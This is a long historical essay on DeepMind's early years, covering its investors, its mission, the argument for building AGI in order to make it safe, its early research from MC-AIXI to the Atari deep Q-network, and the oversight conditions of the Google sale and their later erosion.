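A university was the obvious alternative, since both scientists already worked in one. Legg gave one reason against it in a comment under his December 2009 post, where he wrote that most of the AGI researchers he knew did not mention AGI in their papers "for fear of being labelled a crank". An academic group would have had to apply for grants for work it could not safely describe as AGI.

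A company could also hire across disciplines. In DeepMind's 2019 review of its first decade, Hassabis wrote that breakthroughs come faster when different disciplines work together, and he traced this to the company's origins in neuroscience and machine learning. He wrote that with hindsight, but it fits how the founders worked. They were a neuroscientist, a theorist of ideal agents and a campaigner, and they would have had trouble finding one university department to employ them all.

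Habit probably mattered too, since Hassabis had already started a company, Elixir, only a year after leaving Cambridge, when Britain had almost no market for such ventures. Mallaby recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* that one London financier took Hassabis to lunch, noted that he played chess and offered him a job trading currencies.

The founders gave up less of academic life than the choice suggests. Their first office was in the attic of a terraced house on Russell Square, across the road from University College London, and Hodson reports that many early recruits came from Europe, where Google and Facebook were hiring less aggressively. But they did give up independence from investors, because a company with no revenue has to keep persuading people to fund its work, while a tenured professor can work on one problem for twenty years.

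The new company was a single team with one research programme, unlike the parent organisation that Legg had proposed in "Funding safe AGI". He was now relying on a single approach himself, though one with fewer constraints than the Singularity Institute's.

### The approach to Thiel

Thiel, who had made his fortune from PayPal and an early stake in Facebook, paid for the Singularity Summit, the annual conference of the Singularity Institute. Hodson writes that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak there, and that his August 2010 lecture was "an alibi" for a minute alone with Thiel.

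In the lecture, Hassabis said that some researchers had tried to write down the rules of thought, which were too subtle to capture, and others had tried to copy the brain's physical wiring, which he compared to tearing open a computer to find out how Excel works. He proposed instead to borrow the brain's general ways of processing information, such as replaying experiences during sleep to extract general principles. His opening slide had a small DeepMind logo, the company's first public appearance, some weeks before the founders registered it.

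Hassabis talked about chess when he reached Thiel, who had played it seriously. He said the best players understand that the bishop and the knight have different strengths despite having the same nominal value. Thiel invited him back the next day, when Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman pitched the company.

Millicosm gives Legg a larger part in this. It reports that Legg took Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. The two accounts are compatible, since Hassabis could have prepared for a year and still needed an introduction. If Millicosm is right, DeepMind reached its first investor through Yudkowsky, who had opposed Legg in the 2008 safety debate, though the introduction would not mean that Yudkowsky endorsed the company.

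The reported sums agree better than they first appear to:

| Source | Thiel's investment | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Hodson | £1.4 million | £2 million raised in all |
| Business Insider, from the *New York Times* | about $2.25 million | DeepMind's first significant investment |
| Mallaby at the Council on Foreign Relations | $2 million | for half of the company |

At the exchange rates of late 2010, £1.4 million was about $2.2 million, so the first two figures match and Mallaby's looks rounded. Hodson's total must cover only the first round, because other investors put in money later. Mallaby says nobody else was crazy enough to invest, but by Hodson's figures other people supplied £600,000, or 30% of that round. Perhaps Mallaby means that nobody else would have led the round.

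Thiel does not seem to have invested out of concern for safety. At the 2009 summit he had said his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, not that robots would rise up, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. His venture firm, Founders Fund, also invested for profit. According to Shortform (2026), which summarises another interview with Mallaby, the partner Luke Nosek championed DeepMind when most people considered AI a dead end, and Thiel encouraged such bets because the greatest returns come from improbable companies. Hodson puts the early investors' eventual return at 5,000%.

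So the largest early shareholder wanted AGI sooner. This may not have affected the laboratory's daily work, but a founder who wanted to pause until safety methods improved would have had to explain the delay to him.

### Jaan Tallinn and the later investors

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to create Skype, had very different reasons for his interest in AI. People sometimes name him with Thiel as one of the company's original backers, but he corrected this himself in a discussion of the sentence "DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel". He took no part in the first round. His investment fund joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company, worth about £4 million at the £400 million that Google reportedly paid. The stake was far too small to give him control, so any influence he had came through conversation.

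*Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records Tallinn's views from that period in an edited call and the weeks of emails that followed. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubted that the Singularity Institute's work was useful, and Tallinn defended it. Tallinn put the probability that people would die in an AGI disaster "in double digits" and gave AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving within two decades. He compared himself to a man with a terminal disease who is simply trying to save himself.

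Tallinn does not name DeepMind in the exchange, but several of his remarks suggest why such a company would appeal to him:

- He thought the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups, "be they commercial or not", and knew of between two and five.
- He expected neuroscientists and AGI start-ups to be the likeliest sources of discoveries that could overturn the institute's work. Among the large companies, he thought only Google might do so.
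- He had found that developers of narrow AI were usually unaware of the dangers of AGI, and that those who were aware had often learned of them from the institute.
- He argued that safety research would help most if the people who eventually built AGI already cared about safety.

DeepMind was an AGI start-up led by a neuroscientist, with a co-founder who had been arguing about friendly AI for years. Tallinn's writing about other groups suggests that he saw a small stake as a cheap way to stay in touch with the company. This would explain how he could support both sides of the dispute between Legg and Yudkowsky, since he thought the problem called for a variety of teams and tactics.

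Elon Musk also bought a small stake. He met Hassabis because Thiel had backed both men's companies. According to Mallaby, Musk called his plan to settle Mars the most important project in science, because people could take refuge there if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis answered that his AI could build its own rocket and follow them. After a long silence, Musk said he wanted to work on AI too.

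### "Solve intelligence"

DeepMind's mission was to "solve intelligence", and then use it to solve everything else. Hodson reports that the wording was the same in 2010 as in 2019. Hassabis once said that "everything else" included cancer, climate change, energy, genomics, macroeconomics and financial systems.

The AGI mission left open what the company would sell, to whom and when. Thiel's partners asked about this and eventually stopped investing. Mallaby paraphrases Hassabis's answer: this was the biggest invention in the history of humanity, and they wanted him to say what the product was? His fallback was to design games, but only to pay for research and keep the company running while it worked on AGI.

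The company may also have set itself a deadline. The notes to the podcast episode *Sebastian Mallaby* refer to a 2010 mission statement "to achieve superintelligence by 2030". If that is accurate, Legg probably influenced the date. The curve that fits his published forecast gives about a 70% chance of human-level AGI by 2030, though superintelligence would have had to follow quickly to meet the deadline.

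The mission, "Solve intelligence, then use it", set no conditions that a machine must meet before anyone switches it on or uses it, as a safety mission would have. It assumed that people would be able to control what they had built. Legg had also left out the condition that people can control the machine when he quoted Good.

The company's slogan is a poor guide to what the founders worried about, especially since they hoped to recruit academics who found the worry eccentric. Legg's blog, his thesis and the 2011 interview are better evidence from the time, but most of the evidence for Hassabis is recollection. He told Mallaby that the first office was perfect because the physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction at a pedestrian crossing on the corner, and "we are the new Manhattan Project". DeepMind told Hodson in 2019 that ethics oversight had been a priority "from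 the earliest days". Both statements may well be true, but Hassabis and the company made them long after such concerns had become respectable.

### The case for building it themselves

Why would somebody who thinks AGI might kill everyone try to build it? Legg had most of the answer by 2008, when he argued with Yudkowsky about the first powerful AGI. It has three premises:

1. Somebody will build AGI whether or not the people who worry about it take part.
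2. Whoever builds it first will largely decide how safe it is.
3. People who take the danger seriously will build it more carefully than people who do not.

If all three are true, worried people who stay out of the race leave the outcome to people who are less worried. They also lack the real designs that Legg thought safety research needed.

The first premise is weaker than it looks, because even if AGI would be built anyway, another team could bring it about sooner. In 2010 very few people were openly trying to build AGI, so one more well-funded team could make a much larger difference than it would in a crowded field. The argument was therefore at its weakest when DeepMind's founders acted on it, unless they were right that other groups would soon arrive.

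Karnofsky gave an argument for the second premise in his emails to Tallinn. He imagined an AGI that only answers questions, and thought its owners could use it to design weapons and take control of the world. Switching it on a day before anyone else would then give them a decisive advantage. Tallinn said this would put each group under enormous pressure to make its system as powerful as possible, to cut the time the system spent waiting for human instructions, and to sabotage its rivals. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but did not think it mattered much, because he expected the first group to win outright.

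The more it matters who builds AGI first, the more reason there is to found a careful laboratory and enter the race, but the harder it is for any laboratory in the race to be careful.

A simple sum sets the gain against the cost. Let q be the chance that the new laboratory builds AGI first, g the amount by which its machine would be safer than a rival's, and h the amount by which the extra competition lowers everyone's chance of a safe outcome. Founding the laboratory helps if

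q × g > h

If a company has a 20% chance of finishing first and its machine is 30 percentage points more likely to be safe, founding it raises the chance of a safe outcome by 6 points. If the added hurry lowers that chance by 4 points, the founders should go ahead. But if ten groups reason this way, each believing it has a 20% chance of finishing first, they cannot all be right, because their chances can add up to no more than 100%. On average, each has at most a 10% chance and a gain of 3 points, which is less than the 4 points lost to hurry. Each group's calculation looked sound, but together they have made a safe outcome less likely. These numbers are invented, but founders do tend to overrate their chances.

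They may also overrate their own caution. Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations that every early AI laboratory began with people saying they must not destroy humanity. If every laboratory sincerely considers itself the careful one, outsiders cannot use the third premise to choose between them.

On his call with Karnofsky, Tallinn compared work on AI safety to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, replied that what people think of as defusing it might be the actions "most likely to set off the bomb". He was criticising the Singularity Institute's theories, but a company that builds AGI in order to make it safe runs the same risk more directly.

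Hassabis's own comparison, to the Manhattan Project, is not reassuring. Many of the project's scientists joined because they reasonably feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the project no longer depended on that fear, and nearly everyone stayed and finished the work. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

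### The hope for a single project

Hassabis thought there should be no race to build AI. According to Mallaby's biography, he believed that one leading project offered the best chance of safe AI, and he imagined bringing elite scientists together in a secluded research centre to work on nothing else. The idea drew partly on the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos and partly on *Ender's Game*, a novel about a gifted boy whom the military trains on a space station to save humanity.

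The plan is attractive because a project with a long lead can pause without losing it. A project three years ahead of its nearest rival could spend two years testing a dangerous system and still be first, while one only three months ahead would be overtaken. Hiring the best researchers in the world would help DeepMind build a long lead, both by speeding up its own work and by leaving fewer of them to work for anyone else.

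But the plan depended on other ambitious people accepting that Hassabis should be in charge. It also depended on DeepMind's successes not tempting anyone to compete, though the company had to show successes to attract staff and money. Hassabis may have helped create a competitor when he persuaded Musk that AI mattered more than Mars. Musk first tried to buy DeepMind and then, in 2015, helped found OpenAI as a rival.

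Others would surely have entered the field eventually, and without DeepMind the race might have been among less thoughtful companies, though nobody can know. But the single project did not happen, as Hassabis has acknowledged. In June 2026, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he described "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history, worried about a race to the bottom among the leading laboratories, and called for regulation quick enough to keep up. Two months later he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026). He had already told Mallaby, according to TBPN Digest, that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward.

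## What DeepMind's early research took from universal AI

By 2011 DeepMind had investors and a mission, but it still had to choose how to build AGI. Researchers close to Hutter had just produced a version of AIXI that ran on an ordinary computer, and Legg was helping to turn the universal intelligence measure into a practical test. DeepMind's first famous result, a system that learned to play Atari video games, used neither, so the theory may have shaped only the company's ambition and not its work.

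DeepMind's early work set up the problem largely as universal AI does, with one agent that faces many environments, learns from a reward and has no knowledge specific to any task. But it used almost none of the theory's methods. The company hired several people from IDSIA and Hutter's circle, though most of them were experts in neural networks or search.

### A version of AIXI that runs

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) described an agent called MC-AIXI. Joel Veness was then at the University of New South Wales, and Hutter was one of his four co-authors. MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by weighing a much smaller class of models instead of every computable environment, and by sampling possible futures instead of searching them all.

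The models are prediction suffix trees, each of which predicts the next bit of the agent's experience from the last few bits. One tree might always look back one bit, while another looks back one bit in some cases and three in others. The agent works like this:

1. It writes its actions, observations and rewards as a string of bits. For each recent pattern, it counts how many 0s and 1s came next. After a zeros and b ones, it gives another 1 the probability (b + ½)/(a + b + 1), so three 1s and one 0 give 0.7.
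2. It averages the predictions of all trees up to a fixed depth. A tree gains weight by predicting well, and simpler trees start with more. With a maximum depth of three, a tree that ignores the past starts with a weight of 1/2, and one that distinguishes three patterns starts with 1/32.
3. It uses this mixture to simulate possible futures, typically 500 for each decision.
4. It takes the action with the highest average reward in the simulations, observes what happens and updates its counts.

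Averaging over the trees one at a time would take on the order of 2^(2^D) steps for a maximum depth of D. Context tree weighting, a technique from data compression, gets the same answer in a number of steps proportional to D. The shorter conference version, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), explains that it does this by giving equal starting weight, at each point in the tree, to stopping there and to looking one bit further back.

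The simulations use Monte Carlo tree search, which had already worked well in programs that play Go. At each point the search picks the action with the highest value of

average reward so far + C × √(log N / n)

where the reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, N is the number of times the search has reached this situation, and n is the number of times it has tried this action there. After 100 visits, an action with 4 tries gets a bonus of about 1.07 × C, and one with 64 tries gets about 0.27 × C. The search therefore concentrates on promising actions but keeps checking the others.

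MC-AIXI came close to the best possible play on eight small problems, including mazes, tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit. But it was slow, needing 5 million steps of experience for the poker and over ten seconds of search per move for a game about listening for a tiger behind one of two doors. The ninth and hardest problem was a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only the walls beside it and whatever is in its line of sight. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

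David Silver, then at MIT, was the fifth author. Veness and colleagues do not say who did what, but they cite four of Silver's papers on search and planning. He specialised in search and learning in games such as Go, so his field was closer to the planning half of MC-AIXI than to the context trees. The planning half mattered less on these problems, since a simpler sampler that built no search tree did almost as well on most of them. The exception was a tiger game in which the player must stand up before opening a door, where the tree search averaged 3.97 points per step and the simpler sampler −0.97.

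Veness and colleagues wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound. Its trees used at most the previous 96 bits. An Atari screen has 33,600 pixels of 7 bits each, or about 235,000 bits, so the agent could take account of fewer than 14 pixels.

### A practical test of universal intelligence

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness approximated the measure with a computable test, much as MC-AIXI had approximated AIXI. They called the test the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Legg gave his affiliation as DeepMind, and Veness had moved to the University of Alberta.

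To avoid computing the complexity of environments, Legg and Veness generated programs at random, one symbol after another, and used each program as an environment. This gives simple environments more weight, as Solomonoff's prior does. They wrote the programs in BF, a minimal language with eight symbols, and added a ninth that produces a random value. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. They also ran each program twice, the second time with rewards and penalties swapped, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

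In runs of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected. An agent that only tracked which action had brought the most reward scored low, several versions of a standard learning method called Q-learning did better, and MC-AIXI came top. The best Q-learning agent used the automatic learning rate from Legg's thesis. In shorter runs, MC-AIXI lost its lead because its model took longer to learn.

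This is modest support for the measure. Legg and Veness judged the test by whether it ranked agents in the order they already thought was right, and they acknowledged that no experiment could show that a test of intelligence is correct. They also tried only one programming language, with small variations. They took some hope from its working on the first try, but Leike and Hutter later proved that an unlucky choice of language can completely reverse the ranking.

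The test had another drawback for a company trying to build AGI: it was hard to tell what a high-scoring agent had learned to do. Legg and Veness looked at some of the environments and found the very short programs dull and many programs of around 30 symbols incomprehensible.

### From random programs to video games

Games offered a way round this, and researchers at IDSIA argued for them in the same month. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, started from Legg and Hutter's definition and restricted the environments to games, which run quickly and interest people. They kept the extra weight for simple environments but replaced the uncomputable complexity with the length of a game's description plus the logarithm of its running time. An agent would have a limited time to learn and would choose when to begin the scored part. They still wanted to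 generate the games at random, from a game-description language.

The Alberta group went further and used games that already existed. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, including Veness, (2012) released software that let a learning program play games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. They argued that a test of general ability needs varied, interesting environments made by someone other than the experimenters, and the Atari had over 500 games that companies had made to sell. To choose their test set, they took the 381 games listed on Wikipedia, narrowed these to 123 suitable ones and picked 50 at random.

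Bellemare and colleagues open by citing Hutter's book and Legg's thesis among attempts to formalise general AI. They later say that the Legg and Veness test has some potential, but that "much more work is required" before such tests are as practical as games designed by people. Veness co-wrote both the test and, within about a year, this assessment of it. There is thus a real link from the measure to the Atari games. But the Alberta group also drew on a long-running interest in general game playing and on reinforcement learning competitions, neither of which depended on universal AI.

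### The Atari system

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) reported DeepMind's first results with this software. The system, called the deep Q-network (DQN), received the screen images, a list of available joystick actions, and the change in the game's score as its reward, but it was not given the rules.

The network took in the last four frames, shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and estimated the future reward for each possible action. Training moved each estimate towards

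reward now + γ × (the highest estimate for the next situation)

where γ discounts later rewards. Suppose that γ is 0.99, a shot earns 1 point, and the best action afterwards has an estimated value of 10. The target is then 10.9. If the network had estimated 9, training changes it slightly to shrink the gap of 1.9. This is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989.

Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, and a network that learns from them in order can become unstable. DQN therefore stored its last million experiences and trained on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. It trained on 10 million frames for each game.

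| Game | Random play | Best earlier learner with average scores | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the human expert on three games but fell far short on Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, where planning further ahead helps. On Space Invaders, its best score was also lower than that of an evolutionary method that used a hand-made object detector.

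In February 2015, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues published the version of DQN that made DeepMind famous, in the *Nature* paper *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. They tested this improved DQN on 49 games, and it beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of them. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall and send the ball behind the bricks. The claim of "human-level" control is generous, because the threshold was 75% of a professional tester's score and DQN reached it on 29 of the 49 games. It did worst on Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders and keys that requires planning far ahead.

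None of this uses the methods from Hutter's circle. DQN does not build a model of the game or simulate possible futures, while MC-AIXI does both. The researchers scored DQN in game points, not AIQ. Tree search could have worked very well. Bellemare and colleagues found that search methods beat their learning agents and simple fixed strategies on 49 of 55 games, but their search used the game software itself to look ahead and took about 15 seconds per action. An agent without that access would have to learn to predict the screen, which MC-AIXI could not do.

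### How far the framework fits

The framework is much easier to recognise. Mnih and colleagues used the same learning method, network design and settings for DQN on every game. The one exception, in 2013, was Space Invaders, where they had the system look at more frames because the lasers blinked and it was missing them. Veness and colleagues had adjusted the planning horizon, the amount of exploration and other settings of MC-AIXI, their approximation of AIXI, for different problems. In this respect DQN was closer than MC-AIXI to the ideal of a general agent.

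In the *Nature* paper, Mnih and colleagues call a single algorithm for many tasks a central goal of general AI, citing Legg and Hutter. According to PBS, Hassabis made a similar point to reporters, saying that IBM's Deep Blue and its quiz-playing system Watson were loaded with chess moves and trivia, whereas nobody had even told DQN the rules.

Still, agents, environments and rewards belong to reinforcement learning in general, and Hutter took them from there. Universal AI adds the requirement that one agent do well across a very wide range of environments. The 2013 paper has 26 references, none of them to Hutter or Legg. Legg was a co-author of the 2015 paper, so its citation may reflect only his involvement. His 2011 interview is better evidence, because in it he had already named learning a wide range of games from raw sights and sounds as a milestone on the way to human-level AI.

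DeepMind counted each Atari game equally, whereas the measure halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. An Atari cartridge holds at least 2 kilobytes of code, or about 16,000 bits. If the code does not compress much, even a 2-kilobyte game's weight in the measure is a decimal with nearly 5,000 zeros after the point. Mastering all 49 games would by itself add almost nothing to an agent's score. People had also chosen the games, which other people had designed to suit human eyes and reflexes.

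*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's idea of judging intelligence by performance in many environments, which DeepMind kept, but rejects their use of Occam's razor to weight those environments. DeepMind may therefore have lost little by leaving out the weighting.

DeepMind also trained a separate network for each game, so a network that excelled at Pong could not play Breakout. This is compatible with the measure, which also starts the agent afresh in every environment. But the measure includes environments that present several games in turn, where an agent has to remember and reuse old skills. Legg's milestone required this too, but DQN did not attempt it, and the limitation lasted for years. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes a 2020 system, DeepMind's Agent57, that succeeded on 57 games, but MIT Technology Review pointed out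 that it still had to retrain for each one.

A smaller difference between DQN and AIXI is in how they treat rewards. During training, Mnih and colleagues counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, so that the same settings would suit games with very different scores. As a result, DQN could not distinguish large rewards from small ones. That distinction is central for an agent like AIXI, which maximises the reward it is given.

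### The people who came

DeepMind hired early from IDSIA, Legg's old institute. IDSIA's *Google acquires the AI company DeepMind* calls Daan Wierstra "the fourth member of DeepMind", and USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* lists Legg, Wierstra, Alex Graves and Tom Schaul as former members of Schmidhuber's group. Both institutions had an interest in advertising the connection, but other records support it. Wierstra and Graves co-wrote the 2013 Atari paper, and Schaul's CV (2014) dates his moves.

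| Person | Link to IDSIA or Hutter | Other training or work | At DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daan Wierstra | Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA | | fourth member |
| Alex Graves | doctorate at IDSIA | Toronto, with Hinton | by 2013 |
| Tom Schaul | IDSIA, 2007–2011 | New York University, with Yann LeCun, 2011–2013 | from 2013 |
| David Silver | co-author of MC-AIXI | Alberta doctorate; co-founded Elixir with Hassabis | by 2013 |
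| Joel Veness | MC-AIXI and AIQ | Alberta | by 2015 |
| Marcus Hutter | created the theory | Australian National University | from 2019 |

Not everyone who worked at IDSIA was a theorist of universal AI. Graves trained recurrent neural networks to read handwriting and recognise speech, and after his doctorate under Schmidhuber he worked with Hinton in Toronto, according to DeepAI's *Alex Graves*. Schaul had written about the universal intelligence measure, but he spent the two years before DeepMind with LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks. In Lugano, Legg gained colleagues who took general intelligence seriously and knew how to train neural networks, and their skill with networks was more immediately useful.

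Veness is the clearest example of someone who brought the theory to DeepMind. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) gives his Google email address as "AIXI", a sign that he was still fond of it. Hutter joined far too late to influence the Atari work. A few others from the same circle, such as Orseau and Leike, joined to work on safety.

According to the contributions listed in the *Nature* paper, Mnih, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Andrei Rusu and Silver developed and tested the algorithms. Silver was the only one of the four who had worked with Hutter, and he had known Hassabis for much longer. Veness helped build the testing platform and write the paper. Legg and Hassabis helped conceive and manage the project, but Legg is not listed among those who wrote the paper. He published little in these years. Business Insider later credited him with three publications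 and reported that he had been chief science officer until the sale to Google. If he passed on ideas from his thesis, he probably did so mostly by helping to choose problems and people.

### What came from elsewhere

The 2013 system's neural network came from deep learning. Mnih had just finished a doctorate in Toronto, and the system ran on graphics-chip software that Alex Krizhevsky had developed there with Ilya Sutskever and Hinton. Kavukcuoglu had worked with LeCun on networks for recognising objects. Mnih and colleagues described neural fitted Q-learning as the closest earlier system. Martin Riedmiller, one of Mnih's co-authors, had published it in Germany in 2005.

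The University of Alberta supplied the games, the earlier scores to beat and much of the expertise in reinforcement learning. The link continued in 2017, when DeepMind opened a laboratory in Edmonton with three Alberta professors, Richard Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski. The university said they would keep teaching at Alberta. Sutton was a founder of modern reinforcement learning and had supervised Silver's doctorate.

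The case for neuroscience rests mainly on experience replay. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, compare it to the way the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, replays recent experiences during rest, and report that DQN did much worse without it. But the 2013 paper, which Hassabis did not co-write, credits the technique to a 1993 report on robots by Long-Ji Lin. Engineers had the technique first, but Hassabis had an independent reason to think it important. In his San Francisco talk of August 2010, three years before the first Atari results, he had already proposed copying the brain's replay of experiences.

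The *Nature* paper ends by thanking three outsiders for discussions: Hinton, Bowling, and Dayan of the Gatsby Unit. Dayan had helped Watkins prove that Q-learning works.

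## The conditions of the sale to Google and the search for outside oversight

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, a few weeks after the first Atari paper came out. Google would now own any AGI that DeepMind built, and the founders did not want to leave every decision about its use to Google.

Oversight here concerns who may decide how people use AGI and who can overrule those decisions. It differs from technical safety, which concerns whether the machine does what its operators intend. A perfectly obedient machine could still help its owner spy on a whole country. Legg wrote in his thesis that power "amplifies intention", and oversight is a check on the owner's intention. Ordinary corporate ethics deals with matters such as the privacy of medical records, where a company already answers to laws and regulators. In 2014 no law settled who should control an AGI, so the founders tried to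 settle it by contract.

### What Google agreed to

Google, Facebook and Musk all bid for DeepMind. Facebook offered more than Google, according to Millicosm, but Hassabis decided that Mark Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Accounts differ on how badly he needed a buyer. Millicosm describes uncomfortable funding constraints, while Hodson reports that DeepMind had plenty of cash. Either way, the rival bids allowed the founders to ask for conditions as well as a good price.

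According to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Hassabis secured a pledge as part of the sale to Google that nobody would ever use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes. The interviewer described the pledge as a signed contract, and Hassabis did not dispute that.

They also asked for an independent body to oversee AGI. Hodson reports that in the year before the sale both companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers. Under the agreement, an Ethics Board would control DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it was created, and Google could not unilaterally take over the company's intellectual property.

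Neither company has published these terms, so outsiders cannot tell what would count as a breach or who could sue over one. Hodson's account of the agreement's legal force rests on one anonymous source. Another source told him that all three founders, including Legg, sat on the Ethics Board. If so, the board was not independent of the people whose work it would oversee, though it was independent of Google's management.

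The agreement covered only AGI, so the board would have nothing to control until someone decided that AGI existed. Until then, Google could use whatever DeepMind built. In September 2026, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, both said AGI had arrived, while Legg said it had not. If a contract gives a board control of AGI, people who disagree about the definition will also disagree about whether the board is in charge.

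### How the weapons promise ended

Google made a public commitment in 2018, after employees protested against a military contract. DeepMind and its founders signed a separate pledge that year.

| Year | Commitment | What it ruled out | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Google's promise to DeepMind | Any military or weapons use of DeepMind's AI | By 2025 Google was selling AI services, including DeepMind's, to the US and Israeli militaries |
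| 2018 | Google's AI principles | Weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms | Google removed both bans on 4 February 2025 |
| 2018 | Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge, signed by DeepMind and all three founders | Taking part in or supporting weapons that attack people without human intervention | Google's 2026 contract with the Pentagon has only weak wording on such weapons |

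Hassabis co-wrote the announcement of the 2025 change. "We're the same people who we were yesterday," he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He told TIME that the world had become much more dangerous, that nobody could assume democratic values would win, and that companies like his needed to work with governments. He said the underlying principle had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

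In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026), a research scientist who resigned over military contracts, objects that this is not a principle. He describes a principle as something people commit to in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later. Hassabis has a point about blanket bans, since the 2014 promise would have stopped Google from helping an army shoot down incoming missiles. Turner would allow missile defence too, but he argues that Google could supply such uses and refuse others. In his case for working with governments, Hassabis gives no reason why Google should not do this.

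In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Both parties agreed that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions. Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, so the government now has some say over technical safeguards as well as over use.

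Google was under pressure. The Pentagon had declared its competitor Anthropic a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Google can also turn down military work. In February 2026, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though it officially cited a lack of resources. But under the April agreement, the Pentagon need not tell Google what it does with the models, and reviewers can't judge uses that nobody describes to them.

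Before Google signed, Turner had sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for modest oversight of military work. Seven senior employees, two of them from the division that sells cloud services, would review contracts and advise the chief scientist. They could delay a deal by at most ten days, and managers could overrule them, but the company's AI staff would learn of this in a yearly report. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy people evaluate the proposal, and Turner says he never got their assessment. He warns that readers can't check his descriptions of private conversations, so this part of his account deserves some caution. The contract terms come from press reports.

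Mowshowitz (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, calls the affair a cautionary tale because Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that something like this would not happen. The founders could bargain for that condition while they owned the company, but by 2025 only Google's managers could enforce it. Hassabis was one of those managers, and he defended the change.

### The safety board at SpaceX

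The search for outside oversight of AGI began soon after the sale. In August 2015 a DeepMind safety board met at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. The guests included Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the networking site LinkedIn. In December Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory with the same goal as DeepMind. Its backers included Hoffman and DeepMind's first investor, Thiel.

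Hassabis was furious. According to a passage in Mallaby's biography that Millicosm quotes, Musk and Hoffman had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard "to double-cross him".

OpenAI's origins predate the meeting, although Hassabis saw it as the starting point. In May 2015, three months earlier, Altman had emailed Musk to argue that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be better if Google did not get there first. The email came out years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk also had older grievances against Google, which had bought DeepMind before he could. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had also told him at a party that it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. Musk's main objection was to Google, though what he heard at SpaceX may have hardened his decision.

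Legg had made much the same argument to Yudkowsky in 2008, but OpenAI's founders cast DeepMind's owner as the careless competitor.

The board failed largely because of who was on it. In 2015 few people outside the laboratories took AGI seriously enough to oversee it, and those who also had money and influence were the most likely to start a laboratory themselves. An overseer has to see company plans that should be kept from a competitor. The *New York Times* reported in 2023 that the board never met a second time. It is unclear how this board relates to the Ethics Board that Hodson described in 2019. They could be the same body with different members, or the founders may have kept the legal panel going after the meetings with outsiders stopped.

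OpenAI's founding also ended any realistic hope of a single leading project. Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime," five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

### Outsiders without power

DeepMind tried outside scrutiny on a smaller scale in health care. In 2016 Suleyman set up a division to build Streams, an app that would warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. Because the app needed sensitive records, he appointed an Independent Review Panel of well-known people from British health care and technology.

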